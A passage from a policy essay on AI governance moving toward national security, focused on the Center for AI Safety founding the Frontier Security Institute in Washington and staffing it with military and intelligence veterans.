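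Organisations that hire security veterans don't always favour the veterans' old agencies. According to Horizon, OpenAI publicly argued that a civilian agency should evaluate frontier models instead of the NSA, while Nakasone, a former NSA director, was on its board. The company may have had commercial reasons, and Nakasone may have disagreed, but the example still fits poorly with the theory that hiring a former intelligence chief makes an organisation want intelligence agencies in charge.

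Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose to lead his AI task force, oversees the intelligence agencies but made his name as a lawyer and financial regulator. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. AI policy can move into the security agencies without a security veteran in charge, because the agencies have the staff and equipment.

### The Center for AI Safety goes to Washington

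The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is the clearest case of an AI safety organisation turning towards national security. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as securitization on behalf of all humanity, without an enemy nation.

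Three years later, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organisation. It would serve as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions, which have to buy, govern and use frontier AI. Its first projects would cover protecting advanced models, how military and intelligence users test them, and AI's effect on stability between states. The announcement was on 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order, so the centre must have planned the institute before then.

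The Frontier Security Institute's leaders are the kind of experienced professionals AI governance has struggled to recruit. Isaac Harris, the executive director, spent 23 years in the Navy, commanded a destroyer, and advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, was once acting secretary of commerce. The research director came from RAND and the head of communications from the Red Cross movement. The institute later added fellows, including another former destroyer captain and people who had worked for RAND and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

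Harris warned in the announcement that the security agencies risked "falling behind" as AI companies advanced quickly. Someone worried about extinction might have preferred a call for the companies to slow down. The stated purpose doesn't mention loss of control, although work on how officers test models could include it.

The shift in emphasis towards security came before these recruits. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had addressed strategists in *Superintelligence Strategy* 15 months earlier. In the announcement he said that frontier AI "is now a national security technology". He apparently hired security veterans because he already held that view, so they can't have caused it, though they may well make it harder to reverse.

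The Center for AI Safety is continuing its older work for now. Its *CAIS Newsroom* lists recent research on the wellbeing of AI systems and on political bias, topics that military leaders would be unlikely to request. The Frontier Security Institute's *For AI Researchers*, from a preview version of its website, calls AI safety "the larger mission" and promises "translation, not lobbying". The institute also offers closed-door meetings between AI companies and government. Engineers could use these meetings to admit a model's faults to the people about to deploy it, but outsiders could not know whether anyone did. The institute could show its independence by publishing a finding that the Pentagon should delay or cancel a purchase, particularly one that the institute's own contacts wanted.
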